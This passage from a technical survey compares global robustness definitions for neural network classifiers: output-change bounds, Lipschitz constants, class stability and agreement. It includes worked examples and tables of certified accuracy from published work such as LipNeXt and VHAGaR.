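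Class stability restricts the scores near a boundary. With two classes, if two permitted inputs have different classes, both margins are below the threshold μ, so the difference between the scores changes by less than 2μ from one input to the other. With three or more classes, this bound can fail, because a small change to an input that is nearly tied between two classes could put a third class, previously far behind, narrowly ahead.

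### Small output changes can leave all the data unprotected

Suppose a network scores an input x as 0.01x for class A and 0 for class B, and the data are two points, 0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B. The network classifies both correctly. At ε = 0.1, no score can change by more than 0.001, yet an attacker can change the predicted class of either point by moving it to the other's position.

The general rule is still correct. It protects inputs with margins above 0.002, and the data have margins of only 0.0005. (Multiplying both scores by 100 would give the original one-input network, in which the same points change class.)

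Class stability does no better here. The minimal robust margin is 0.001, which is 2% of the largest margin on the domain from −5 to 5. That percentage is lower than any in VHAGaR's results table, yet neither data point has the required margin. The ⊥ construction shows the problem most clearly, because both points are too close to the boundary to pass its check and the certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 is therefore 0%. Any of these global guarantees needs to be reported with the number of real inputs it protects.

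### Where agreement fits

Class stability at a threshold τ implies agreement at τ and at every higher threshold. Athavale and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If x and x′ are both confident, x alone already meets the condition for class stability, so x′ must have the same class. (On a convex domain, the midpoint argument extends the conclusion to twice the distance.)

A limit of Δ on the change in each score guarantees agreement for margins above Δ, half the 2Δ required for class stability. If x has class j and x′ has a different class k, with both margins above Δ, then j leads k by more than Δ at x and trails it by more than Δ at x′. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by more than 2Δ, which is impossible if each score changes by at most Δ. For probabilities, the threshold is 0.5 + Δ/2 instead of 0.5 + Δ, so a limit of 0.1 guarantees agreement when both top probabilities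 are above 55%.

Athavale and colleagues give a counterexample to the converse, described earlier, with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. But raising the threshold to about 0.82 would give class stability in that example, so the example leaves open whether a higher threshold would always do so.

Agreement does not imply class stability. Suppose the score for class A is −0.5 below x = 0, rises to 10 between 0 and 0.01, and stays there, while the score for class B is fixed at 0. The confidence for B is never more than about 0.62, so at τ = 0.75 the system accepts only predictions of A. Agreement then holds trivially at every distance, because all accepted predictions are the same. Yet at ε = 0.1 the input 0.05, which the network assigns to A with confidence above 0.9999, can move to −0.05, where the network predicts B. Class stability therefore fails at every threshold that the network's confidence exceeds.

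*Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on classifiers built from decision trees, points out that the definition by Leino and colleagues does not apply to ordinary classifiers, which have no ⊥ output. The version with a confidence threshold largely answers this objection, since any classifier that outputs a confidence can abstain when that confidence is below the threshold.

### Local versions, and training for one to get another

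Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four local definitions. Each concerns all inputs within ε of a given image:

- Classification robustness requires all of them to get the image's correct class.
- Strong classification robustness requires the correct class to have a probability above η at all of them. The experiments use η = 0.52.
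- Standard robustness requires the output at each of them to be within δ of the output at the image.
- Lipschitz robustness requires the output to change by at most L times the distance from the image.

As with the global versions, Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness, here with δ = Lε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5. Casadio and colleagues note that some models satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. ReLU networks always satisfy Lipschitz robustness for some L, because they consist of finitely many linear pieces. For these networks, standard robustness fails to imply Lipschitz robustness only because ε and δ do not determine L.

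Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 7 that the network classifies correctly with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image raises the confidence to 91%, the class stays the same, but the output changes a great deal. If the confidence falls to 49% and the network classifies the image as a 9, the class changes although the output barely moves.

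In their examples, a 7 is recognized with 85% confidence. Under both definitions, a fall to 83% is acceptable and a fall to 45% that turns the 7 into a 9 is a failure. Their conclusion that the definitions agree on confident images holds in only one direction. With δ = 0.1, standard robustness guarantees that every correctly classified image above 60% confidence keeps its class. A stable class doesn't guarantee standard robustness, because a fall from 95% to 60% keeps the class but exceeds the limit of 0.1.

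Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the two class-based definitions where possible, because their requirements can contradict each other. If two training images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, some inputs between them would need to have both classes. This is a good argument against the definitions they studied, but a weaker one against class stability, because the network can give such images a low confidence and class stability then requires nothing of them. They also concede that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret. Lipschitz robustness is the hardest, because it relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs, and in most applications nobody knows what that ratio should be.

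They then tested whether training a network for one property also gives it another. They trained networks with 30 hidden neurons on images of clothing and German traffic signs. During training, they penalized violations that an attack found near each image, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. They used the Marabou solver to check the properties on 200 test images from each dataset. The table gives the share of images for which each property held.

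| Images | Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing | Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Clothing | Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
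| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Casadio and colleagues found that training for Lipschitz robustness was the best way to get standard robustness, and they take this as evidence that one should train for the stronger property. But their settings favoured that result. At a distance of 0.1, the Lipschitz property with L = 10 lets the output change by at most 1, while the standard property allows a change of 10. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have worked as well, but they don't report trying it.

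The last column also gives a practical example of small output changes that do not protect the class. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness met the output limit on 97% of the traffic signs but provably kept the correct class on only 4.5%. By the rule above, limiting the change in each score to 10 guarantees the class only for images with a margin above 20, and most of these images evidently had smaller margins.

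Training for strong classification robustness barely improved classification robustness. The number of robust images rose from three to four for clothing and from one to two for traffic signs, which is too small a change to mean anything. One possible reason is that the networks output scores cut off at −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, because Marabou cannot handle softmax. Unlike a probability above 0.52, a score above 0.52 does not guarantee that a class wins. If the penalty used these scores, as the description of the experiments suggests, the networks were not trained for the property in the theory.

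The zeros for Lipschitz robustness may be partly due to the solver, since Casadio and colleagues say that the property is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. In separate tests on networks with 100 hidden neurons, the clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness withstood attacks on that property. The same tests showed little transfer between the families, as training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness. Random perturbations were almost useless as a test because they left standard robustness intact in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in more than 98%.

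### One specification language for both families

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, proposed a language that can express the output-change bound, the Lipschitz condition and agreement with ⊥. A specification has two parts, and both are small neural networks that an engineer writes by hand instead of training:

1. The input part generates the pairs to compare. It takes an input x and an offset of at most ε per coordinate, adds them, and clips the result to the domain to get x′.
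2. The output part takes the scores of both runs and returns one number, which is 0 or more exactly when the pair is acceptable.

Two copies of the classifier sit between these parts, and the whole arrangement forms one larger network. Boetius and Leue prove that the classifier has the global property exactly when this larger network never returns a negative number. An existing verifier can therefore check a global property without new algorithms, if it accepts networks with this kind of branching structure. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that does.

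The output-change bound and agreement have the same input part but different output parts. For the output-change bound, the returned number is Δ minus the largest change in any score. Agreement uses "or" and "and", which become the maximum and minimum of score differences, since max(a, b) is at least 0 exactly when a or b is. The Lipschitz condition also needs the inputs, because the permitted change depends on how far apart they are.

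Boetius and Leue do not cover class stability with a margin threshold, but their language can express it as the maximum of two numbers. One is μ − margin(x), which is positive when x is below the threshold. The other, call it s, is 0 or more when some class has the highest score in both runs. Take the one-input network and the pair 0.4 and −0.1. Class A leads by 0.4 in the first run and trails by 0.1 in the second, and B does the opposite, so s is the better of −0.1 and −0.4, which is −0.1. With μ = 0.5, the result is max(0.1, −0.1) = 0.1, and the pair is acceptable. With μ = 0.3, it is max(−0.1, −0.1) = −0.1, and the pair is a counterexample. (An input with a margin of exactly μ is exempt here, unlike in the original definition.)

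The paper contains no experiments. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that specialised techniques such as the interleaving twin-network encoding will still be necessary. For now, a common language would mainly let researchers run several verifiers on exactly the same property, or check a property for which nobody has built a special tool.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | What it guarantees | What satisfies it trivially | What it misses |
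|---|---|---|---|
| Output-change bound | No output moves by more than Δ between inputs within ε of each other. Margins above 2Δ, or confidences above 0.5 + Δ if Δ limits probabilities, keep their class. | Constant or nearly constant outputs; any network with bounded outputs, if Δ is large enough | Inputs with small margins can change class. A large change in score counts as a failure even if the class is safe. |
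| Global Lipschitz constant | Outputs change by at most K times the distance, so the output-change bound holds with Δ = Kε for every ε. | Constant or nearly constant outputs; any ReLU network, if K is large enough | The same as above. One steep region also determines K for the whole domain. |
| Class stability | Every input above the threshold keeps its class under every permitted change. | A threshold that no input reaches; a network that predicts only one class | Scores can jump within a class. Confidence can fall far enough to force an abstention. Inputs below the threshold have no protection. |
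| Agreement | Two nearby inputs that the system accepts have the same class. | A classifier that always abstains, or that accepts only one class | A confident prediction can become an abstention or a different class with low confidence. An uncertain prediction can become a confident wrong one. |

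## Whether a limit on steepness everywhere is too strict

The global guarantees that require the least computation, such as the abstention rule of Leino and colleagues, depend on a single Lipschitz constant K for the whole input space. Several researchers have suspected that such a limit on steepness is too strict for a classifier. A classifier must give different answers on the two sides of a decision boundary, and a sharp change there does no harm if no data lie nearby.

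### One steep region sets the constant

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme case in which two training points, at 0 and 1, belong to different classes and the network's output jumps halfway between them. The output is flat around both points, so moving either point by less than 0.5 doesn't change the output. Yet the network has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the slope at the jump is infinite.

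The steep region can also be far from the boundary. In the modified one-input network from the previous section, the first score equals x up to x = 3 and then rises with slope 50 until x = 4, while the second score stays at 0. Suppose the data are at −2 and 2, and ε = 1. Both points have a margin of 2, and a permitted change can reduce it by at most 1, so neither point can change class. But a certificate based on the global constant of 50 requires a margin above 50, so it certifies neither point. Computing a separate constant for the region around each point (a local Lipschitz constant) gives 1, which is small enough to certify both.

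*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduces a bound that is provably better than multiplying layer norms, but lists its reliance on a global constant as a limitation because such a constant can be conservative.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the scores need to be smooth only around the data. They first measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four image datasets.

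| Dataset | Usual ε in attacks | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A classifier can be correct and robust at two images of different classes only if the images are more than 2ε apart. Every distance in the table is at least 3ε. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few bad images to get these figures. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. They acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, not every image that could belong to a class.

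They then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct at every data point and stays correct under any change smaller than r. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and it picks the class with the lowest score. At a data point, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change smaller than r moves each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

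The function Yang and colleagues use is smooth everywhere, although they present this as a result about local smoothness. Moving an input a given distance changes its distance to a set of points by at most that amount. This holds whether or not data lie nearby, so each score has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The proof therefore supports a global limit just as well as a local one.

### A gentler score with the same classes

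Leino and colleagues proved a more direct reply to the charge. If local constants certify every point in some finite set S, there is another function whose global constant certifies the same points and gives them the same classes. For two classes, take a single score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The replacement score g comes from the following steps:

1. By the midpoint argument, two points of S with different classes must be more than 2ε apart.
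2. Divide the input space into cells so that every input is in the cell of its nearest point in S. (Mathematicians call this a Voronoi tessellation.) Keep only the walls between cells whose points have different classes. These walls form the new decision boundary.
3. Let the size of g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these walls. Make it positive in the cells of one class and negative in the cells of the other.
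4. The global constant of g is 1. For two inputs on the same side of the boundary, the distance to the nearest wall cannot change faster than the input moves. For two inputs on opposite sides, the line between them crosses a wall, so their distances to the nearest wall add up to no more than the distance between them.
5. Every point s in S is more than ε from every wall. Any input z on a wall has two equally near points in S with different classes, and one of them, t, has a different class from s. The points s and t are more than 2ε apart, and z is at least as close to t as to s. So z must be more than ε from s.

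Every point in S therefore has a score larger than ε in size, which is what the certificate requires when K = 1.

For the data at −2 and 2, the only wall is at 0, so g(x) = x. Both points pass the check at ε = 1, and the slope is 1 instead of 50. For the network that jumps halfway between 0 and 1, the construction gives g(x) = x − 0.5, which predicts the same classes as the original. The class still changes abruptly at 0.5, but the score passes through 0 gradually. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, points out that a classifier that uses more than one class can never itself be Lipschitz. The limit always applies to its scores, so it doesn't prevent the sharp change between classes that a classifier needs.

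Leino and colleagues' result covers only a finite set of points, and g may classify other inputs differently from the original network. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction that avoids both restrictions. It scores each input by its distance to the original classifier's decision boundary, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. Under a mild technical condition, this score has a constant of 1 and gives every input its original class. Since the size of the score is the true distance to the boundary, a global certificate at ε passes every input that is more than ε from the boundary. In principle, then, a classifier can meet a global limit without losing any correct predictions or certificates. Béthune and colleagues also extend their results to more than two classes.

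They give an even shorter argument that the limit does not reduce accuracy. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant K. Dividing all its scores by K gives a network that has a constant of 1 and predicts the same classes, so a limit on K alone excludes no ReLU classifier.

Dividing the scores does not produce better certificates either, because certificates depend on the size of the margins relative to K, and both shrink by the same factor. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary network, ResNet-56. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to 0 within an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.07. A network trained with K = 1 certifies a distance of about 0.24. Rescaling ResNet-56 could also bring its K down to 1, but the class would still change at about 0.07.

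### Functions that exist and functions that training finds

These proofs show only that suitable functions exist, not that training can find them or that anyone can compute a bound close to their true constant. Writers often treat these three claims as one when they argue about global limits.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) begins by proving that robust classifiers with a small global Lipschitz constant exist, although Béthune and colleagues quote it to illustrate the belief that Lipschitz networks cannot express enough. The proof assumes that examples of different classes are more than c apart. Its function is 1 at each example of one class and −1 at each example of the other, and changes steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2. The function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and still classifies an example correctly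 after any change smaller than c/2.

In the ℓ₂ norm, 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away. Some function with a small global Lipschitz constant could therefore certify 95% of the images in each dataset at half these distances, about 2.03 for MNIST and 2.29 for CIFAR-10. No trained network comes close to this on CIFAR-10.

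One reason is that these functions memorize the examples. Huster and colleagues warn that their function would probably generalize poorly, since it outputs 0 for any input far from every example. Leino and colleagues' function g gives each new input the class of the nearest example, which is a crude way to recognize photographs. Leino and colleagues also caution that training may not easily produce the networks they prove exist.

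Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that this gap can be unavoidable. For any size of training set, they construct a family of learning problems, each of which has a classifier that is correct and robust on all the data. An algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate linear classifier from a training set of that size, because the sign of one coordinate always gives the class. But no algorithm can reliably learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust from that much data. Well-separated classes are therefore not enough to guarantee success in training, though the problems are artificial and the theorem doesn't show that photographs are like this.

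Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy of early Lipschitz networks to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is low only when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Suppose that K = 1 and two examples of different classes are at −0.1 and 0.1. If both get the same margin, the best possible scores are −0.1 and 0.1, which give the correct class a probability of only 0.525. The loss remains high even though both examples are classified correctly, so training may sacrifice accuracy on such pairs to enlarge the margins of easier examples. Multiplying the scores by 100 inside the loss raises the probability to 0.99995 without changing the network's Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature.

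With a suitable temperature, a small network with a constant of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which shows that the limit does not prevent a network from fitting very complicated boundaries. Neither figure is a certified accuracy. Lowering the temperature generally improved robustness but reduced accuracy. In the extreme case, a network can have the largest possible average certificate, counting wrong predictions as negative, and still be wrong almost half the time.

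Robust training methods without a global limit also lose accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, using a standard attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The most robust method in their main comparison, TRADES, penalizes changes in the output near each training image. It gave 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% under attack, but about 91% under attack on the training images, so much of the robustness the network learned did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised accuracy under attack to 52.3%. These figures are for one attack, and results under others could differ. Lipschitz networks therefore probably lose at least some of their accuracy because of robustness in general rather than the global limit.

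In 2018, Huster and colleagues had found a different problem. Their networks had similar certificates on training and test data, and more layers or longer training barely helped, which suggested the networks were too limited to fit the training data. The newest architectures have a problem closer to the one Yang and colleagues found. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) increased a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters without adding data. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ distance of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset.

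More training data can also help. Brau and colleagues report that adding images from generative models has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite Prach and Lampert, who found on CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. At that rate, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the gain.

### Computing a bound close to the true constant

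A network's Lipschitz constant may be small even if nobody can prove it. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast on every network, so certificates use upper bounds, usually a product of layer norms.

The limitations in the title of the 2018 paper concern these bounds. Huster and colleagues use the example of the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the two layers have norms of 1 and 2, so the product is 2. They prove that no ReLU network can compute this function with a product below 2. The gap between the product and the true constant widens as the slope changes more often, and no finite product is enough for a sine wave that continues forever. A method that analyzes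 two layers together correctly gives 1 for |x|, but it still gives 2 for another simple function whose true constant is 1.

Penalizing the product during training therefore discourages even smooth functions. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST. A stronger penalty first increased the distance they could certify, then reduced accuracy with no further gain in robustness. They called for networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and also have a tight bound.

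Many later designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its ℓ₂ length. A product of layer norms is a loose bound when the direction that one layer stretches most is not the direction that the next layer stretches most. This mismatch cannot occur between orthogonal layers because they stretch all directions equally.

LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices with three other ideas:

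- An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, which would make it no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. It approximates this rotation to save time and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.
- Most image networks combine neighbouring pixels with a convolution, a weighted sum applied at every position. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels and lets the orthogonal matrices mix them.
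- In place of ReLU, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The function |x|, for which ReLU layers could not give a bound below 2, is now a building block with a bound of 1.

In theory, networks with a built-in constant of 1 can be as expressive as Huster and colleagues hoped. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that two such designs can approximate every function whose constant is 1. One design sorts small groups of values instead of using ReLU, and the other uses ReLU with connections that skip layers. The proof for the sorting design uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the ℓ₂ norm, which most certificates use. Both proofs cover only networks with a single output, and it is not known whether they extend to networks with one output per class.

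A global limit on steepness rules out standard attention layers, which are central to language models. These layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have built versions with a bounded slope, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from attention layers) with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

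A bound that is tight in theory can still fail in a running program. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the 2021 code, and Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic during training. Rounding errors could leave its matrices not quite orthogonal, so the stated constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as in the final check.

Randomized smoothing, the slower method based on noisy copies of each image, also has a global limit. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard transformation of the smoothed probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is true for every input and any underlying network, so the constant can be found without analyzing the network.

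### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Leino and colleagues certified 63% of MNIST test images at an ℓ₂ distance of 1.58, several percentage points better than any earlier method. This was early evidence that training could make a global constant useful. The computed bounds were much tighter for their networks than for ordinary ones. Their result was still far short of the 95% at 2.03 that the distances between digits in the dataset would allow.

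Results on photographs have improved greatly since then. The next table shows the clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Hu and colleagues reported for LipNeXt and three earlier networks. The distances 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 in the ℓ₂ norm.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
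| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

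LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 93.8% that Yang and colleagues got from ordinary training in 2020. The comparison favors LipNeXt, which used a very large network and additional generated images, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a global limit must make a classifier inaccurate. The generated images also account for much of the progress. BRONet gained 12 points at the largest distance when it had them, while LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 1.3 points at that distance when both use this kind of data.

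The certified distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an ℓ₂ change of 36/255 spread evenly over them would move each by less than one brightness level out of 255. A suitable function could certify 95% of the dataset at a distance of 2.29, which is about sixteen times as large.

ImageNet, with its larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is much harder. The best LipNeXt network has two billion parameters and reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet had reached 52.3% and 40.7% with generated images and less than a twentieth of the parameters, so certified accuracy has barely improved at this distance. The improvement is larger at a distance of 1, where LipNeXt reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Larger networks may still help, since clean and certified accuracy both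 rose steadily with width in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of the two ImageNet distances. Both networks have the same architecture and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the one trained for the larger distance is 16 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The limit on steepness is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. The network trained for the larger distance is less accurate because it was trained to have larger margins.

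## What a confidence threshold measures

Class stability and agreement do not need a limit on steepness, but both need a confidence threshold. Their proponents justify the threshold by arguing that inputs near a decision boundary have low confidence. Athavale and colleagues say this is typically true. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen go further and infer that an input with high enough confidence is far enough from the boundary.

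Continuity guarantees low confidence at the boundary, but scores can rise very steeply on either side, so a high-confidence input can still be close to the boundary. Class stability is a precise version of the stronger claim that high-confidence inputs are far from the boundary. It requires every input above the threshold to be more than ε from every input of another class. A proof of class stability establishes this claim for one network instead of assuming it. If the claim is only roughly true of a network, the threshold has to be high, and the guarantee covers few inputs.

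### Margins and distances on test images

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how closely margins follow distances to the decision boundary in networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images (*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*). They call a network margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one nearer the boundary has the smaller margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every ε, some margin threshold perfectly separates the inputs that are robust at ε from the rest. Class stability requires less, because inputs below its threshold may be robust too.

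For each of 10,000 test images, an attack searched for the smallest change that would alter the class. The rank correlation between these distances and the margins was as high as 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. It was strong for all but two networks, both of which were trained directly for larger distances to the boundary. The premise therefore holds fairly well for attack-resistant networks on images like those tested. A global definition also covers other kinds of inputs, and the experiment did not test the premise on them.

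A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure this ordering, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. Suppose class A scores x when x is positive and 0.1x when x is negative, while class B always scores 0. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the input −4 has a margin of 0.4 while the input 1 has a margin of 1, even though −4 is four times as far from the boundary. At ε = 0.5, class A needs a threshold of 0.5. On the domain from −5 to 5, the only input of class B with that margin is −5, so a single threshold for the whole network would leave almost all of B unprotected. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid this problem by giving each class its own threshold. The threshold for B would be just above 0.05, which protects 90% of its inputs.

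### The same decisions at a different scale

Multiplying both scores of the original one-input network by a positive number k gives scores of kx and 0. This changes neither the predicted classes nor the distance from each input to the boundary, so at ε = 0.5, 90% of the domain keeps its class for every k.

The confidence does change with k, and is above 0.75 when |x| is above ln 3/k, or about 1.10/k. Class stability at τ = 0.75 and ε = 0.5 therefore holds only for k up to about 2.20. With k = 4, the input 0.3 has a confidence of 0.77, and changing the input by 0.5 can move it to −0.2, which has class B.

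| k | Largest score change, and minimal robust margin | Lowest τ for class stability | Inputs with confidence above 0.75 | Class stability at τ = 0.75 | Inputs that keep their class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0% | holds, but vacuously | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 78% | holds | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 89% | holds | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 95% | fails | 90% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 98% | fails | 90% |

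Agreement also depends on the scale k, but it holds up to k ≈ 4.39, twice the limit for class stability. An output-change bound depends on k as well, because a small enough k keeps the output change within any fixed Δ. The abstention rule of Leino and colleagues does not depend on k, because it compares margins with Lipschitz bounds and k multiplies both.

Engineers often rescale a network's scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by a number T, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. This is the same as setting k = 1/T, and it can invalidate a claim of class stability at a fixed τ even though no decision changes. In the table, raising k from 2 to 4 breaks the property at τ = 0.75. The property still holds at τ = 0.90, because inputs that had confidence 0.75 now have confidence 0.90.

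With two classes, this conversion is always exact. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the lower scores, so a confidence threshold has no exact equivalent after rescaling. A margin threshold does have one, because rescaling divides the margin by T. A TwoSafe proof also carries over, since the verifier converts τ into a required lead between scores before checking.

### Dividing by the largest margin

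Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's percentage of the largest attainable margin is independent of k but depends on the single most confident input in the domain.

The modified network from earlier, whose first score rises from 3 to 53 between x = 3 and x = 4, makes the same decisions as the original. At ε = 0.5, class A still needs a margin of 0.5, but the largest margin is now 53 instead of 5, so the percentage for class A falls from 10% to 0.9%. The modified network therefore looks ten times more robust, although the same inputs keep their class in both networks.

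Counting the inputs above the threshold avoids this. In both networks, 90% of class A's inputs have a margin of at least 0.5. The share stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves the order of the margins within a class. For a deployed system, the most useful version is the share of held-out images above the threshold.

Another option is to choose the threshold from data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, do this for six mild changes to an image, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression:

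1. Apply the changes to a set of calibration images, which need no labels, and measure how far the vector of scores moves in ℓ₂ distance.
2. Multiply each image's largest movement by √2. A change can alter the class only if the margin is no larger than this, because the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise its rival equally.
3. Take a high value from the resulting list as the threshold. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, it is the 950th smallest.
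4. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold.

The chance that a new image gets a certificate and still changes class is then at most 5%, provided the image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The limit held in all 84 runs. Multiplying the scores by k multiplies both the movements and the margins by k, so the same images pass. The guarantee is much weaker than class stability because it covers six chosen operations instead of every change within ε, and it permits some failures.

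### Guarantees that cover nothing

With k = 0.2, the highest confidence anywhere on the domain is 0.73. No input has confidence above the 0.75 threshold, so class stability holds vacuously for every ε, even one large enough to turn any input into any other. The network still makes the same decisions as the others in the table.

Anyone who can rescale a network can therefore make it pass at a fixed τ. Raising τ until few inputs remain has a similar effect. Athavale and colleagues found that higher thresholds generally shorten verification, because they leave a smaller region to check. A fast proof at τ = 0.99 may mean that the network is robust, or that the proof covered only a small region. TwoSafe searches for a confident input. Finding one shows that the guarantee is not empty, but not that it covers many real inputs.

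Many trained image classifiers are at the other extreme. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. That implies a margin above 11.5, while a confidence threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6, so more than half of the images would meet that threshold. Across three datasets, between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs had a margin below 1. For networks like these, a threshold of 0.75 excludes so few inputs that class stability comes close to requiring robustness everywhere and will probably fail.

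### How VHAGaR's thresholds compare with real images

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also report the largest margin that any image in the dataset reaches. The table compares that margin with their thresholds for the 100-neuron digit network trained with adversarial examples. The percentages are shares of the largest margin the network can produce, and the most confident dataset images reach 73%.

| Perturbation | Minimal robust margin | Upper bound divided by the dataset maximum |
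|---|---|---|
| Black 9 × 9 square in the corner | 4% | 0.05 |
| Brightness by up to 0.1 | 22% | 0.30 |
| Brightness by up to 0.25 | 37–38% | 0.52 |
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 0.79 |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 72% | 0.99 |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 1.11 |
| Any values in a square of up to 9 × 9 near the centre | 93% | 1.27 |

When each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the threshold is higher than the margins of even the most confident images. The guarantee is therefore close to worthless for handwritten digits, although it is not strictly vacuous, because some possible inputs reach the threshold. The thresholds for brightness and for a black square in the corner are well within the range of margins in the data.

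Each threshold is an average over pairs of an original digit class and a target class. The threshold for a single pair can be higher or lower, so some pairs may be covered even where the average exceeds 73%.

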